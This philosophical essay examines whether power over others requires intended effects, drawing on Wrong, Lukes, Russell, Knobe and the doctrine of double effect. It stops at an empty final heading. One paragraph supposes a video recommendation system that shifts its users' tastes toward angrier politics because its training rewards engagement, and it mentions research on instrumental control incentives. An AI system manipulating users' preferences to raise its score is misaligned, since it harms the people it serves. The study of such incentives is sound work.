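# Intended and incidental influence in judgements of power over others

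## What it means for influence on others to be intended or incidental

Power over others is an agent's capacity to affect what other agents do, want or believe. The agent can be a person or an organisation able to decide and act as one body, such as a company, a union or a state. Social theorists disagree about much beyond this definition, including whether the effects must be intended. People and institutions constantly change other people's lives as a by-product of doing something else. The American sociologist Dennis Wrong used the word "power" only for effects that the agent intends, while the British political theorist Steven Lukes also uses it for some effects that nobody intended.

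Suppose a supermarket chain opens a large store on the edge of a village. Within two years the butcher, the baker and the greengrocer have closed. Villagers who used to meet by chance on the main street now drive to the store and back, and some old people who used to talk to somebody every morning no longer do. The chain has changed what the villagers do, though it only intended to sell groceries. Wrong and Lukes disagree about whether cases like this are exercises of power.

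### Having power and exercising it

Lukes (2005) insists in *Power* that power is a capacity, which can exist without anybody using it. He takes from the philosopher Anthony Kenny two mistakes people make about this. One is to equate power with its exercise, as political scientists did when they measured power by who won recorded decisions. The other is to equate power with the resources behind it, such as money or weapons. Lukes remarks that the United States discovered in Vietnam that having military superiority was not the same as having power.

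The supermarket chain had power over the village shops before it started building. If it owned the field and held planning permission, it could ruin the butcher whenever it chose, and a butcher who knew this might decide not to renew his lease. The chain would then have affected him without doing anything. A chain with a billion in the bank but no permission to build would have plenty of resources without having this power over him.

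Intentions belong to particular acts, so whether the chain meant to close the butcher is a question about an exercise of power. The question about its capacity is whether it could close him if it wanted to. Lukes notes that an ability to produce intended effects might cover only what an agent actually intends, or also what it might hypothetically intend. On the hypothetical reading, the chain has power over the butcher even under a theory that requires intended effects, because it could close him on purpose. Such a theory implies only that the chain did not exercise this power when it closed him incidentally. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* defines power by control instead of intention, so that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. The chain also has power under this definition, if its staying away would have kept the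 shops open.

### Five kinds of effect

A single action has many effects on other people, and the agent may not relate to all of them in the same way. It helps to separate five kinds of effect.

| Kind of effect | What makes it that kind | In the village |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted as an end | The agent acts for the sake of it | The chain's founder grew up in the village and wants her old neighbours to eat fresh vegetables; they now do |
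| Wanted as a means | The agent's plan works through it | Villagers move their weekly shopping to the new store |
| Foreseen but not wanted | The agent expects it, and the plan would work without it | The butcher, the baker and the greengrocer close, as the chain's analysts predicted |
| Unforeseen but foreseeable | The agent did not expect it, but could have found out with the knowledge available at the time | Villagers stop meeting; a visit to three similar villages would have shown the chain as much |
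| Unforeseeable | Nobody could have found out at the time | The baker's daughter moves away to look for work and, twenty years later, leads a national political party |

An effect is intended if the agent wants it as an end or as a means. All other effects are side effects, whether or not the agent foresaw them, and a side effect on other people is incidental influence. Dennis Wrong counts only intended effects as power, while Steven Lukes also counts unintended effects that the agent could have foreseen.

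Whether an effect is intended depends on the agent's plan, and whether it is foreseeable depends on what the agent could have learned. A side effect can therefore be completely expected. People blur this distinction when they say "they knew exactly what would happen" as though that proved they meant it to happen. "Not wanted" means only that the agent is not acting in order to get the effect. The directors of the chain may regret the closures or not care about them at all.

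The five kinds are harder to apply to organisations, because someone must first decide whose beliefs count as the organisation's. Suppose an analyst in the chain's planning department wrote a memo predicting the closures, but no director read it. Whether the chain foresaw the closures depends on whether the analyst's beliefs count as the company's.

### Telling a means from a side effect

The distinction between intended and incidental influence depends mostly on the boundary between a means and a foreseen side effect. The standard illustration is a pair of pilots described by Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action, in a 1987 passage that Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Both pilots plan to drop bombs to weaken the enemy and help win a war. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school to kill the children and terrify the population. Strategic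 Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant next to the school. He knows that his bombs will also kill the children, and after much worry he has concluded that the gain outweighs their deaths. Both pilots expect the children to die, but the deaths are a means to victory only for Terror Bomber.

The example is part of a long debate about the doctrine of double effect, a principle usually credited to Thomas Aquinas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that, under this principle, an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Bratman separated the psychological question from the moral one. In the fuller quotation in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, he allows that someone can accept that the two pilots' intentions differ and still doubt that the difference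 matters so much morally. With power, it is similarly useful to separate whether the closing of the shops was a means from whether it has to be a means to count as power.

The distinction between the two pilots also applies to chains that open in the village. A predatory chain sells below cost until the butcher closes and then raises its prices, so its plan depends on the closure. An ordinary chain may also cause the butcher to close, but it wants the villagers' custom and would be just as content if the butcher somehow stayed open.

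The usual way to tell such agents apart is to ask whether they would change their plan if the effect failed to occur. In his 1980 lectures *Morality and Consequences*, Jonathan Bennett asked of a similar pair of bombers whether each would have been less likely to fly if he had believed that no civilians would die. The terror bomber should say yes and the other pilot no. Bennett pointed out that their answers depend on how much else one changes along with that belief.

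Suppose each pilot is asked whether he would call off his raid if he believed that no civilians would die. If their other beliefs stay the same, both say no, because the terror bomber still believes that his raid will lower enemy morale. If they also change everything they would infer from the absence of deaths, both say yes. The pilot targeting the factory thinks that nobody can destroy it without killing civilians, so he would infer that the factory was still standing. The question distinguishes the two only if each pilot revises his beliefs about what the deaths would cause but keeps his beliefs about what would cause the deaths. The terror bomber would then expect morale not to fall and would call off his raid, while the other pilot would still expect to destroy the factory and would fly.

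In the village example too, asking whether a chain would have opened had it expected the shops to survive requires holding fixed the villagers' switch to the new store. If the villagers still switch but the butcher survives on orders from restaurants, the ordinary chain opens as planned. The predatory chain does not, because it cannot raise its prices while he is still trading. Without holding the switch fixed, a director of the ordinary chain might also say that it would not have opened, since surviving shops suggest loyal customers and therefore an empty supermarket. That answer is mistaken because it reasons backwards from the closures to their cause.

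Even on the right reading, the test needs revising, because an agent can have several reasons for one act. The predatory chain can be trying to get rid of the butcher even if it would have opened for the ordinary profits alone. Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, therefore asks whether the absence of the effect would give the agent some reason to drop or change the plan, even if other reasons outweigh it.

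Kamm also describes a case in which the test gives what she considers the wrong answer. A state bombs a military facility, civilians die, and the community is too grief-stricken to rebuild the facility quickly. The raid would have been pointless if the community were going to rebuild quickly, so the state would not have bombed without the deaths, and the test classes them as intended. In Kamm's view, the state bombs because the deaths will occur, which is different from bombing in order to make them occur. She suggests also asking whether the agents would have taken a further step to kill the civilians if they had survived the bombing, supposing that step was easy, safe and undetectable. If not, the deaths were a condition of the plan and not an aim.

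One can dispute her verdict, since the deaths do sustain the military gain. The second question is still a good one, because it identifies a difference that the people affected can feel. A chain that needs the butcher gone will match his discounts and bid for his lease, while one that merely expects him to go will leave him alone if he finds a way to stay. Bennett considered the same contrast in the bombers. A terror bomber who sees a survivor climb out of the rubble has a reason to drop another bomb, and the other pilot has none. Bennett argued that this difference disappears when the outcome is certain, and that both pilots will dodge defences and repair bombsights to stay on a course that ends in civilian deaths. He accepted that the two men intend different things but could not see why it should matter morally. His argument concerns the pilots' guilt, but for someone working out how to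 survive next to a powerful agent, outcomes are rarely certain, and it matters a good deal whether the agent will counter their efforts.

Di Nucci objects instead that Bratman's story leaves out what the pilots believe. If both think that either raid would weaken the enemy, then Terror Bomber has chosen the far worse of two ways to get the same result, which explains what is wrong with him without appeal to double effect. If their beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber may refrain from targeting the school only because he does not think that killing children would help him win. With Terror Bomber's beliefs, he might have targeted it too. So the test identifies an agent's plan but reveals little about his character. Because the plan depends on beliefs, a side effect can become a means as soon as the agent learns that it is useful. The ordinary chain, for example, could become predatory once it learns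 what it could charge without a butcher nearby.

Popular opinion doesn't help much in deciding whether influence was intended or incidental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Joshua Knobe indicating that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Villagers who hate a chain's new store will be inclined to say that the chain meant to put the main street's shops out of business, but their opinion is weak evidence of what the chain intended.

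### What a concept of power is for

How much the distinction between intended and incidental influence matters depends on why someone is asking about power. The philosopher Peter Morriss asked what people need a concept of power for, and answered that they need it for practical, moral and evaluative purposes. Lukes, who had found no other author addressing that question, builds on Morriss's answer.

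The practical purpose of judging power is to find out who can do what to whom. Morriss cites Brian Barry's remark that the powerful people in any society must include those whom the CIA would want to bribe. The baker deciding whether to buy a new oven is asking a practical question, and his shop will close whether the chain ruins it deliberately or as a side effect. The chain's intentions matter to him only as a guide to what it will do next. Politicians are in a similar position. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, argue that capitalists constrain governments just by pursuing their normal business, because a government's electoral prospects depend heavily on how capitalists behave. A finance minister who kept track only of deliberate pressure would misjudge how free she is to act.

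For the moral purpose, we judge power to settle whom to hold responsible. Morriss thinks that a lack of power serves mostly as a defence here, since a person who shows that she could not have affected an outcome escapes responsibility for it. The chain's plans also matter for this purpose, as does what it knew or could have found out. Many people would blame the predatory chain more than the ordinary one for identical closures, and it would be strange to blame either for something that nobody could have known.

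The evaluative purpose is to judge a whole society by how free it leaves its members. Morriss distinguishes the complaint that people lack the power to meet their own needs from the complaint that they are in somebody else's power, since either can be true without the other. He holds that a critic of social arrangements does not have to show that anyone intended or foresaw the harm. There may not even be a single agent who caused it. *Nobody to Shoot?*, by Hayward and Lukes, discusses American cities where the poor and black residents lacked decent housing partly because white middle-class families had moved to the suburbs, each for its own reasons. Hayward wants the study of power to include such results, while Lukes would call them structural and keep "power" for agents who could have made a difference. The village butcher's case raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since his shop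 closed because his own customers gradually took to driving elsewhere.

One test may not serve all these purposes. Asking what the chain intended is useful in an argument about blame. The baker needs to know what the chain can do and how it would react to him. Someone comparing the village with its neighbour may not need to know what the chain intended.

A similar question arises with AI systems. Suppose a company trains a recommendation system only to keep people watching videos, and after a year its users' tastes have changed, perhaps toward angrier politics or shorter clips. The change could be a side effect, like the supermarket's effect on conversation in the village. It could also be a means. People with the new tastes may be easier to keep watching, in which case the training rewarded the system for producing those tastes. There are no directors to question about the system's plan,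 so researchers use a mathematical version of Bennett's question. They look for an instrumental control incentive, which is roughly a change in the system's expected score that comes from its influence on a particular variable.

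## The view that power requires intended effects

In *Power* (1938), the British philosopher Bertrand Russell defined power as "the production of intended effects". He treated power as a quantity. If two people want similar things, and one gets everything the other gets and more, the first has more power. Russell admitted that the comparison fails when people succeed at different things. He imagined two artists who both want to paint well and to be rich. One succeeds in painting well and the other in becoming rich, and Russell saw no way to estimate which has more power. He still thought it easy to say roughly that someone who achieves many intended effects has more power than someone who achieves few.

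Russell measures power by the aims a person achieves, so changing a million lives by accident does not count towards it. Dennis Wrong kept this feature when he reworked the definition, first in the 1968 article *Some Problems in Defining Social Power* and then in his book *Power: Its Forms, Bases and Uses*. He defines power as the capacity of some people to produce "intended and foreseen effects" on others. The American sociologist G. William Domhoff quotes this definition in *Studying Power*, on the website Who Rules America?, and describes it as a slightly altered version of Russell's.

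Wrong's changes to Russell's definition are bigger than they look. He defined power as a capacity, whereas Russell had defined it as something that happens. He also confined it to effects on other people, so lifting a boulder doesn't count. Domhoff explains the words "intended and foreseen" as a way to rule out accidental success. Suppose a shopkeeper puts up a stern notice to make teenagers stop gathering outside his shop. None of them reads it, but it happens to cover the window through which they were watching his television, so they leave. The notice had the effect he intended, but only by luck, and he couldn't count on doing it again.

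### Why Wrong does not count every effect

Wrong observes that people affect each other whenever they interact. If every such effect were power, everybody would have power over everybody they met, and the word could not distinguish certain people and relationships from the rest, which is what people use it to do. Power must therefore differ from social influence in general, and Wrong proposes that the difference is intention.

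Wrong's examples of unintended influence are everyday ones. An overprotective mother changes her son's character without meaning to (Wrong writes that she "feminizes" him, which now seems dated). A distracted boss says good morning without much warmth and leaves an employee in despair. A woman at a party listens politely to a man, who takes it for sexual interest. Wrong's point is only that such effects are everywhere. *The Social Anatomy and Dynamics of Power* (Dissident Voice, 2022), a popular article based on his book and Lukes's, repeats his concession that unintended effects may influence people more profoundly than direct efforts do.

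Lecture notes from a 2005 university course that uses Wrong's definition contain a better example. A behavioural scientist watches two neighbours who have a hedge between their gardens. Whenever the first neighbour steps outside, the second goes indoors, so the scientist concludes that the first has power over the second. The first neighbour is astonished to hear this, because he wasn't wearing his glasses and had no idea that anybody was there.

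Definitions of power that do not require intention also cover some very ordinary behaviour. In *Power and Influence*, Zaaiman (2020) reports the political theorist Ruth Zimmerling's objection to writers who count any response that one person triggers in another as a result of power. When two pedestrians walk towards each other and both swerve, each has triggered a response in the other. These writers would have to say that each pedestrian exercised power over the other, which is not a useful description of the encounter.

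Most of Wrong's argument is persuasive, but the last step has much less support than the others. He has shown that a useful concept of power must leave out most of what people do to each other, but not that intention should determine what counts. Requiring a significant effect would also exclude the pedestrians. In a passage that the sociologist John Scott quotes in a textbook also called *Power*, Lukes speaks of agents "significantly affecting the thoughts or actions of others", and swerving on a pavement is not significant. Other possible criteria are what the agent ought to have known and whether the influence runs mostly in one direction.

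Requiring intended effects also fails to exclude some cases that a critic of broad definitions might not want to count as power. Roderick Martin, in an extract from *The Sociology of Power* in Perlego's *Power and Authority*, complains that treating power as causation makes the term imprecise. He contrasts a man who shouts a warning, causing somebody to jump out of the way of a car, with a man who causes somebody to patrol a forest in South Vietnam. These cases are very different, as Martin says, but the man who shouts intends the other to jump. Wrong can accept this because he treats persuasion as a form of power, so he can say that both men exercised power in different forms. Anyone who thinks that only the second man exercised power needs another condition, such as a threat of punishment.

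### Two commands and a side effect

Suppose a mayor orders everybody off a riverbank before a flood, and they go because he told them to. The mayor has exercised power under both Russell's and Wrong's definitions, and very few people would disagree.

If the order backfires, two hundred people who would have stayed at home might come down to the river out of curiosity. In 1957 the American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed that "A has power over B" could be replaced with "A's behavior causes B's behavior". By that definition the mayor has power over the two hundred sightseers, because his order caused them to come. For Russell and Wrong, he has failed to exercise power. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, reaches the same conclusion about a would-be leader who commands her subjects to march and hears only a loud refusal. She caused the refusal, but it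 would be odd to say she had the power to achieve it. Backfiring commands are the best cases for the intention test, because a purely causal definition does not distinguish being obeyed from being defied.

The third case is a side effect of the successful order. A man who sells ice cream on the riverbank loses the sales from his best afternoon of the year, as the mayor knew he would. The mayor's plan would have worked just as well if the man had sold everything on the high street instead, so the loss is neither an end nor a means. By Russell's definition, the loss is not part of the mayor's power. Wrong's definition seems to exclude it too, because it requires effects to be "intended *and* foreseen".

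According to Scott, Wrong's 1979 book allows that an incidental effect can be an exercise of power, but only if the agent foresaw it. Dissident Voice explains that when effects are unanticipated, the powerful person no longer commands the situation. The mayor did command the ice cream seller's afternoon, since he knew that giving the order would ruin it and that withholding the order would not.

Wrong therefore draws the line between effects the agent foresaw and effects the agent did not, so it is slightly misleading to describe him as counting only intended effects, even though his definition reads that way. He agrees with Lukes about the ice cream seller, but they disagree about people who suffer from something the agent overlooked and could have found out.

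Counting foreseen effects as exercises of power makes the concept more realistic, but it also weakens the argument that led Wrong to require intention. People foresee very many of their effects on others. A woman who takes the last seat on a train knows that the man behind her will have to stand. If that is an exercise of power, then power is nearly as common as social interaction, and Wrong needs a further condition about how much the effect matters.

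### Acting without a particular aim

In *Power and Intention* (1971), the political scientist D. M. White objected to the intention test on different grounds, arguing that writers on power overrate how much people reason about what they do. He thought the agent's state of mind was relevant, but that exercising power normally requires a "favorable attitude" to the effects, which is a weaker condition than intention.

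Abizadeh develops one of White's examples, a prime minister who has to act when she can't predict what any of her options will lead to. She intends none of the particular consequences, but it would be absurd to conclude that she has no power to affect events outside her office. A defender of the intention test can reply that a general intention, such as keeping the economy stable, is enough. Anthony de Crespigny, another theorist who tied power to the will of the person exercising it, had already distinguished general intentions from "particular intentions" about specific actions. But this reply is not available if the prime minister followed a rule of thumb, or did what procedure required because she thought it was her duty, without aiming at any result. She would still have used the powers of her office.

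White's condition is too broad, whereas Russell's is too narrow, because almost anybody can be pleased about almost anything. For example, a landlord may be delighted that his tenants have started being polite to each other since he painted the stairs. White saw that his criterion was very general and concluded that power could not be analysed precisely.

Abizadeh is less pessimistic. He requires that the agent's favourable attitude towards an effect help to explain why the agent acted. He imagines a film mogul who uses his control over actresses' careers to coerce them into sex. Women in the industry come to fear him and start deferring to his artistic judgement on set. Years later he goes to prison. He aimed at neither result, but he liked the deference because of the same general wish to subordinate women that led him to commit the crimes. Abizadeh counts the deference as something the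 mogul's power achieved, but not the prison sentence. The intention test would treat both results alike, as unintended effects, which seems wrong.

Abizadeh then adds a second way to qualify as exercising power, which makes the account very broad. An agent can favour a whole package of consequences, including the fact that her own agency brings them about, while disliking some of them. For example, a lieutenant may regret that his subordinates have started to copy his opinions, because he wanted independent advice. Abizadeh thinks the lieutenant may still be exercising power, provided that he likes having power over his men and prefers the package as a whole. Abizadeh says the same about industrial "disrupters" who only want to muck around and see what happens.

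Each of these verdicts is plausible, but together they depend heavily on whether the agent enjoys being effective. Two civil servants could apply the same rule to the same thousand families, and only the one who liked running things would qualify as having power by this route, a difference the families would struggle to see as relevant.

### The careless powerful

Carelessness poses a more practical problem for Wrong. If unforeseen effects don't count, an agent can exercise less power by knowing less. Suppose two mining companies each drain a valley's wells. The first learned from a groundwater survey that the wells would run dry, and dug anyway. The second skipped the survey to save money and didn't foresee the effect. By Wrong's standard, only the first company exercised power over the valley's farmers. Lukes's example of a drug company that never finds out that its product is dangerous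 raises the same problem.

Part of the answer is that the second company still has power over the farmers, as the supermarket chain had over the butcher, because it could presumably have drained the wells on purpose. But the farmers want to complain about what the company actually did.

Another reply is that the farmers can make their complaint without the word "power", by saying that the company was negligent or had a terrible influence on the valley. People can study or condemn something without calling it power. Guzzini (1993) recommends a similar division for international politics. He keeps "power" for agents and uses "governance" for effects not due to any particular agent, because he thinks a concept of power that keeps widening becomes overloaded. Dissident Voice adds that holding the powerful responsible for every effect, even those they could not have anticipated, would credit them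 with divine knowledge.

The last point is fair, but it doesn't excuse a company that could have bought a survey. Guzzini's two terms also don't cover the dry wells, which a particular agent caused without foreseeing them, so a third term is needed. "Influence" is the obvious choice, and it works as long as people take influence as seriously as power. Whether they do depends more on readers and officials than on concepts. If a legislature sets up an inquiry into "corporate power" and its staff use Wrong's standard, they may never contact the careless company.

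### Affecting and effecting

Peter Morriss tried to settle the relation between power and influence by looking closely at the words. As Zaaiman explains, Morriss holds that influence is a matter of *affecting* and power a matter of *effecting*. To affect something is to change it or impinge on it, while to effect something is to bring it about or accomplish it. Many dead people still affect others, but they can't accomplish anything.

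Abizadeh uses an example from Morriss to distinguish affecting something from effecting it. A man pulls out his wallet to give money to a beggar, and a thief sees the wallet and robs him. The man affected what the thief did, since the thief would not have robbed him otherwise, but he did not effect the robbery. If he had been a police officer trying to catch a known thief, the same action would have been an exercise of power.

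This resembles Russell's view, except that Russell's definition requires an actual intention. Morriss treats power as an ability, so it depends on what the agent could bring about if she wanted to, whatever she actually intends. John Stuart Mill, the Victorian philosopher, deplored the legal power that marriage gave him over his wife, and may never have intended to use it. In Abizadeh's view he still had it, because he could have got his way if he had wanted to.

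This approach also better explains the case of the neighbour without his glasses. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen murder a police officer without telling him, because they correctly guess that he would want it. The godfather did not act, and he neither intended nor foresaw the murder. Like the neighbour, he affected someone's behaviour without knowing. But the henchmen follow the godfather's wishes, whatever those are, so they would have left the officer alone if he had wanted that, whereas the man next door would have gone inside even if the neighbour had wanted company in the garden.

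Brian Barry would resist calling this power, since he wanted to distinguish people who do well by exercising power from people who passively benefit from what others do. He is right that the godfather exercised no power that day, but it is harder to believe that his henchmen's obedience is just good luck.

The phrase "if the agent chose" raises a difficulty about knowledge. A stranger at a locked safe is physically able to dial the right numbers, but he doesn't know them, so if he chose to open the safe he would almost certainly fail. An agent unaware of its side effects is in a similar position. Abizadeh gives an example based on the plays of Plautus, in which a household god has arranged things so that whenever a master tries to treat his slave badly, he ends up treating her well, and vice versa. The master affects her life every day, but never in the way he intends. Once he notices the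 pattern, he makes her suffer when he wants to by trying to be kind.

The master's physical abilities and the slave's position are the same before and after. Only the master's knowledge has changed, and that change has turned a series of accidents into power. If this is right, agents gain power over other people just by learning the side effects of their actions. The second mining company would have gained some power by reading a survey, even if it had then left the valley alone.

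A definition based on ability is also less useful to the valley's farmers for judging the past. They can use it to list what the company could bring about and decide whom to fear or lobby, but it does not determine whether draining the wells last spring was an exercise of power. That depends on whether exercising power requires the company to have intended the result, foreseen it, or only caused it.

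### The company chairman

Some researchers prefer the intention test because it seems purely factual. Whether an agent intended a result is a question about psychology, which one can apparently answer without deciding whether the result was good or bad. An experiment by the American philosopher Joshua Knobe makes this harder to believe.

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Knobe gave each of 78 people in a public park in Manhattan one of two short stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits and also affect the environment, harming it in one story and helping it in the other. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms or helps the environment as predicted.

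Knobe asked readers whether the chairman had harmed, or helped, the environment intentionally. Of those who read about harm, 82% said yes, compared with 23% of those who read about help. In both stories, the chairman knows about the effect, is indifferent to it, and acts only for profit. Knobe found a similar gap with a story about a lieutenant who sends his soldiers into, or out of, the line of fire. He also asked how much blame or praise the men deserved on a scale from 0 to 6, and the averages were 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

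The result has held up well in repeat studies. Many Labs 2, a replication project that reported in 2018, ran the chairman story with nearly 8,000 people in many countries and found a bigger difference than Knobe had. Other researchers have found the same pattern in Hindi speakers and in preschool children. But the pattern is not universal. In a 2017 comparison of eight cultures by Erin Robbins, Jason Shepard and Philippe Rochat, it was weaker in several places. In rural communities in Samoa and Vanuatu it was reversed, and people were more likely to call the good side effect intentional.

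Psychologists and philosophers disagree about the explanation. Knobe thinks that moral judgement is part of how people understand intentional action. Edouard Machery, a philosopher of science, suggested in 2008 that people are responding to costs. He told people about a man who orders the largest smoothie in a shop. When the smoothie came with a commemorative cup that the man didn't care about, 45% said he had got the cup intentionally. When it cost a dollar more than before, which he didn't care about either, 95% said he had paid the extra dollar intentionally, although paying it isn't immoral. But Machery's explanation doesn't make intention a neutral test of power. Harm to other people is also a cost, so the test would still pick out harmful side effects more readily than helpful ones.

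Suppose a political scientist wants to know which companies have power over a town, and asks residents which changes each company made intentionally. One factory has poisoned the river as a by-product of making paint, and another has cleaned it up as a by-product of filtering water for its own machines. Both companies foresaw their effect on the river and didn't care about it. If the residents answer like the people in the park, the first factory will appear to have power over the river and the second will not, so the political scientist will have measured disapproval along with power.

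She could avoid much of this by not using the word "intentionally". When Knobe asked in a later study whether it was the chairman's *intention* to harm the environment, fewer than a third of people said yes. The effects an agent wants as an end or a means are a narrower category than the effects people will call intentional. The chairman wanted the harm as neither, since he would have been just as willing to start the programme if it had left the environment unharmed. By Russell's standard, applied strictly, he exercised no power over the environment in either story. Wrong's looser standard also gives the same result for the good and bad side effects, since the chairman foresaw both. By that standard, the programme's effects on people living nearby would also count as an exercise of power if he foresaw them.

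The strict version of the test can therefore be fairly neutral, but it needs evidence about what the agent would have done if the effect had not occurred, which is scarce for most organisations. Researchers usually have to rely on testimony from employees, rivals and angry neighbours, who tend to use phrases like "they did it on purpose" and "they never meant to" in their ordinary sense. The political scientist would learn more by asking the paint factory's former managers what they would have done if the poison had disappeared before it reached the river.

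## The view that unintended effects can be power

Steven Lukes would ask whether the paint factory's former managers knew, or could have found out, what the poison would do to people downstream, and whether they could have stopped it. If so, he would say that the factory exercised power over those people, whatever its managers were trying to achieve.

Lukes first took this position in a 1974 book, which he reissued in 2005 with two long new chapters. When it first appeared, American political scientists were arguing about who ran their cities. Robert Dahl had studied New Haven by recording who won when people openly disagreed about issues such as urban renewal and school desegregation. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that the city had no ruling elite. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that people also have power when they keep an issue from coming up, and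 that they can do this "consciously or unconsciously". Lukes went further and argued that power can shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance.

If power includes teaching others to accept an arrangement, it is hard to require that power be intentional. People who teach this have often accepted the arrangement themselves, and many are unaware that they have taught anyone anything.

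### A company that kept quiet

Lukes's main example comes from a 1971 book by Matthew Crenson about why some American cities took so long to act on air pollution. East Chicago and Gary, neighbouring cities in Indiana, had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, while Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on a single company, US Steel, which had built the city. As Lukes retells it, US Steel's reputation was enough to keep the issue from coming up for a long time, and the company barely had to do anything. One campaigner remembered its executives nodding sympathetically, agreeing that the pollution was terrible and never taking a side.

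Two cities can differ in many ways, so Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. He found that pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power. Comparing cities matters because, for Lukes, any claim that A exercised power over B implies that B would otherwise have thought or acted differently. What the losing side wanted is obvious in a public fight, but when nobody complains, a researcher has to work out what people would have done. East Chicago gives some idea, and so does the fact that very few people want to breathe polluted air, at least if they can have clean air without losing their jobs.

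The US Steel example is better evidence that power can work without action than that it can work without intention. The executives may have kept quiet because they had noticed that keeping quiet worked. Lukes doesn't need to settle whether they intended the effect, since by his account US Steel exercised power either way.

He has to decide which failures to act count, because everybody fails to do countless things. He uses a baseline of expectation. A failure to act can be an exercise of power if acting was feasible and would have made a significant difference, and if one could hold the agent responsible for not acting. US Steel could have announced that it would accept pollution controls. A barber in Gary could have announced the same for his own chimney, but this would have changed nothing.

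### Not knowing what one is doing

Lukes distinguishes three things that people may be unaware of while they exercise power: their motives, how others interpret their actions, and the consequences.

A father who forbids his daughter to take a job in another city may sincerely believe that he is worried about crime, when in fact he is afraid of living alone. An observer who offers this Freudian explanation disagrees with the father about his motive. Lukes thinks this difficulty is familiar and not specific to power. Whatever his motive, the father knows that he is keeping his daughter at home.

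Misinterpretation is a different case. Suppose a manager idly asks an employee whether he has ever thought about working in the Leeds office, and the employee goes home and tells his family that they are moving. Lukes says that cases like this pose no particular problem, but he seems to dismiss them too quickly. The employee's reaction is a consequence of the question, so whether the manager exercised power should depend on whether she could have predicted it. Likewise, Dennis Wrong's distracted boss, whose cool greeting leaves an employee in despair, would have exercised power if he could have predicted the employee's reaction with a moment's thought.

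Lukes finds ignorance of consequences much harder, and he compares two industries. In his drug company example, the scientists and managers do not know that their drug is dangerous. Lukes thinks the company still exercises a power of life and death over the public, because it could have taken steps to find out. Cigarette companies were also selling a deadly product before anybody supposed that smoking might be harmful, but in his view they did not exercise this power, because nobody had the knowledge they would have needed.

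For Lukes, an effect the agent did not foresee can be an exercise of power if the agent could have found out about it and could have acted otherwise. The effect must also be significant. In 1974 Lukes required the effect to harm other people's interests, but by 2005 he accepted that power can also serve those interests.

| Case | Russell | Wrong | Lukes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company sells a drug that it knows to be dangerous, for the profits | Not an exercise of power, because the harm is a side effect | Power | Power |
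| A company sells a dangerous drug without checking it | Not power | Not power | Power |
| A company sells cigarettes before anybody suspects them | Not power | Not power | Not power |

The number of deaths could be the same in every row, whether those who die are the smokers in the last row or the patients in the others, so Lukes's test clearly does not measure how much a company affects people.

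The view also implies that a company can start exercising power over people because of someone else's research. Suppose a doctor publishes the first good evidence that smoking causes cancer, and a cigarette maker that has never heard of him carries on exactly as before. On this view, the company was only selling cigarettes before the article came out, and afterwards it is exercising a power of life and death. It is hard to accept that the article changed what the company can do to people, but it makes good sense to say that it changed what the company has to answer for.

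The words "could have found out" don't specify how much effort the agent should have made to find out. A firm can nearly always learn more by spending more. Few people would have much sympathy for the second mining company if it skipped a survey that would have cost a day's profits. They would have more if finding out had required twenty years of research into a kind of rock that geologists barely understood. Lukes calls the relevant failure to find out "remediable", and he admits that applying the test requires historical judgements about what people of the time could have thought of.

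Powerful agents can also affect what knowledge is available. Suppose the early cigarette companies had hired every scientist able to study tobacco smoke and set them all to work on flavour. The companies would then be part of the reason the knowledge was unavailable. It would be fairer to treat them like the drug company, since they could have given the scientists a different task.

### Why Lukes brings in responsibility

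Lukes draws the line here because he thinks the point of locating power is to fix responsibility for the results of particular agents' action or inaction. People do not usually blame someone for a result he could not have known about or could not have prevented, so Lukes does not call it an exercise of that person's power. He found support in the American sociologist C. Wright Mills, who used the word "fate" for events beyond the control of any group compact enough to identify, powerful enough to decide and well enough placed to foresee the results.

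The requirement that the agent could have acted otherwise arose from a dispute among Marxists. Nicos Poulantzas treated the people who run a state as carriers of a system whose structure determines what they do. Ralph Miliband objected that this made them mere functionaries. Lukes thinks that agents usually have some choice within structural limits. On this view, a minister who had no alternative had no power over the result, and nobody would have power in a society where structure determined everything. For an organisation, Lukes asks whether its members could have combined to act differently.

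By 2005 Lukes had collected several everyday examples of unintended power. Powerful people receive deference without seeking it. Pollsters can influence the election they are trying to measure. An official who follows the same procedure for years may begin to affect people in new ways because circumstances have changed. Lukes and Haglund add investors whose decisions put strangers out of work or give them work. It would be odd for a study of who has power in a society to leave out all these people, and a strict intention test would exclude most of them.

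Lukes also suggests, less convincingly, that other things being equal, agents have more power if they also produce significant consequences they did not intend. By his test, the mayor whose order to leave the riverbank brought two hundred sightseers down to it seems to have exercised power over them, if he could have guessed that they would come. A mayor whose orders backfired like this every week would then be very powerful. Lukes concedes that effects which frustrate an agent's intentions may show a lack of power to control events, but he still wants to hold the agent accountable. That is reasonable, because the mayor used the powers of his office badly and should answer for the crowd, but the size of the crowd does not measure how much power he had.

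The American political theorist William Connolly also linked power to responsibility, in *The Terms of Political Discourse* (Connolly, 1993), which first appeared in the same year as Lukes's book. He treats power, interest, freedom and responsibility as connected concepts whose meanings people continually dispute. He sees these disputes as part of politics, and he wants norms of responsibility to play a larger role in it. If he is right, someone who calls a company powerful is both describing it and inviting it to answer for something, so one should expect the company to object to the word.

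Lukes says that any analysis of power is partly a value judgement, so Joshua Knobe's experiments are less of a problem for him than for people who prefer the intention test because it seems neutral.

### Whether the argument is circular

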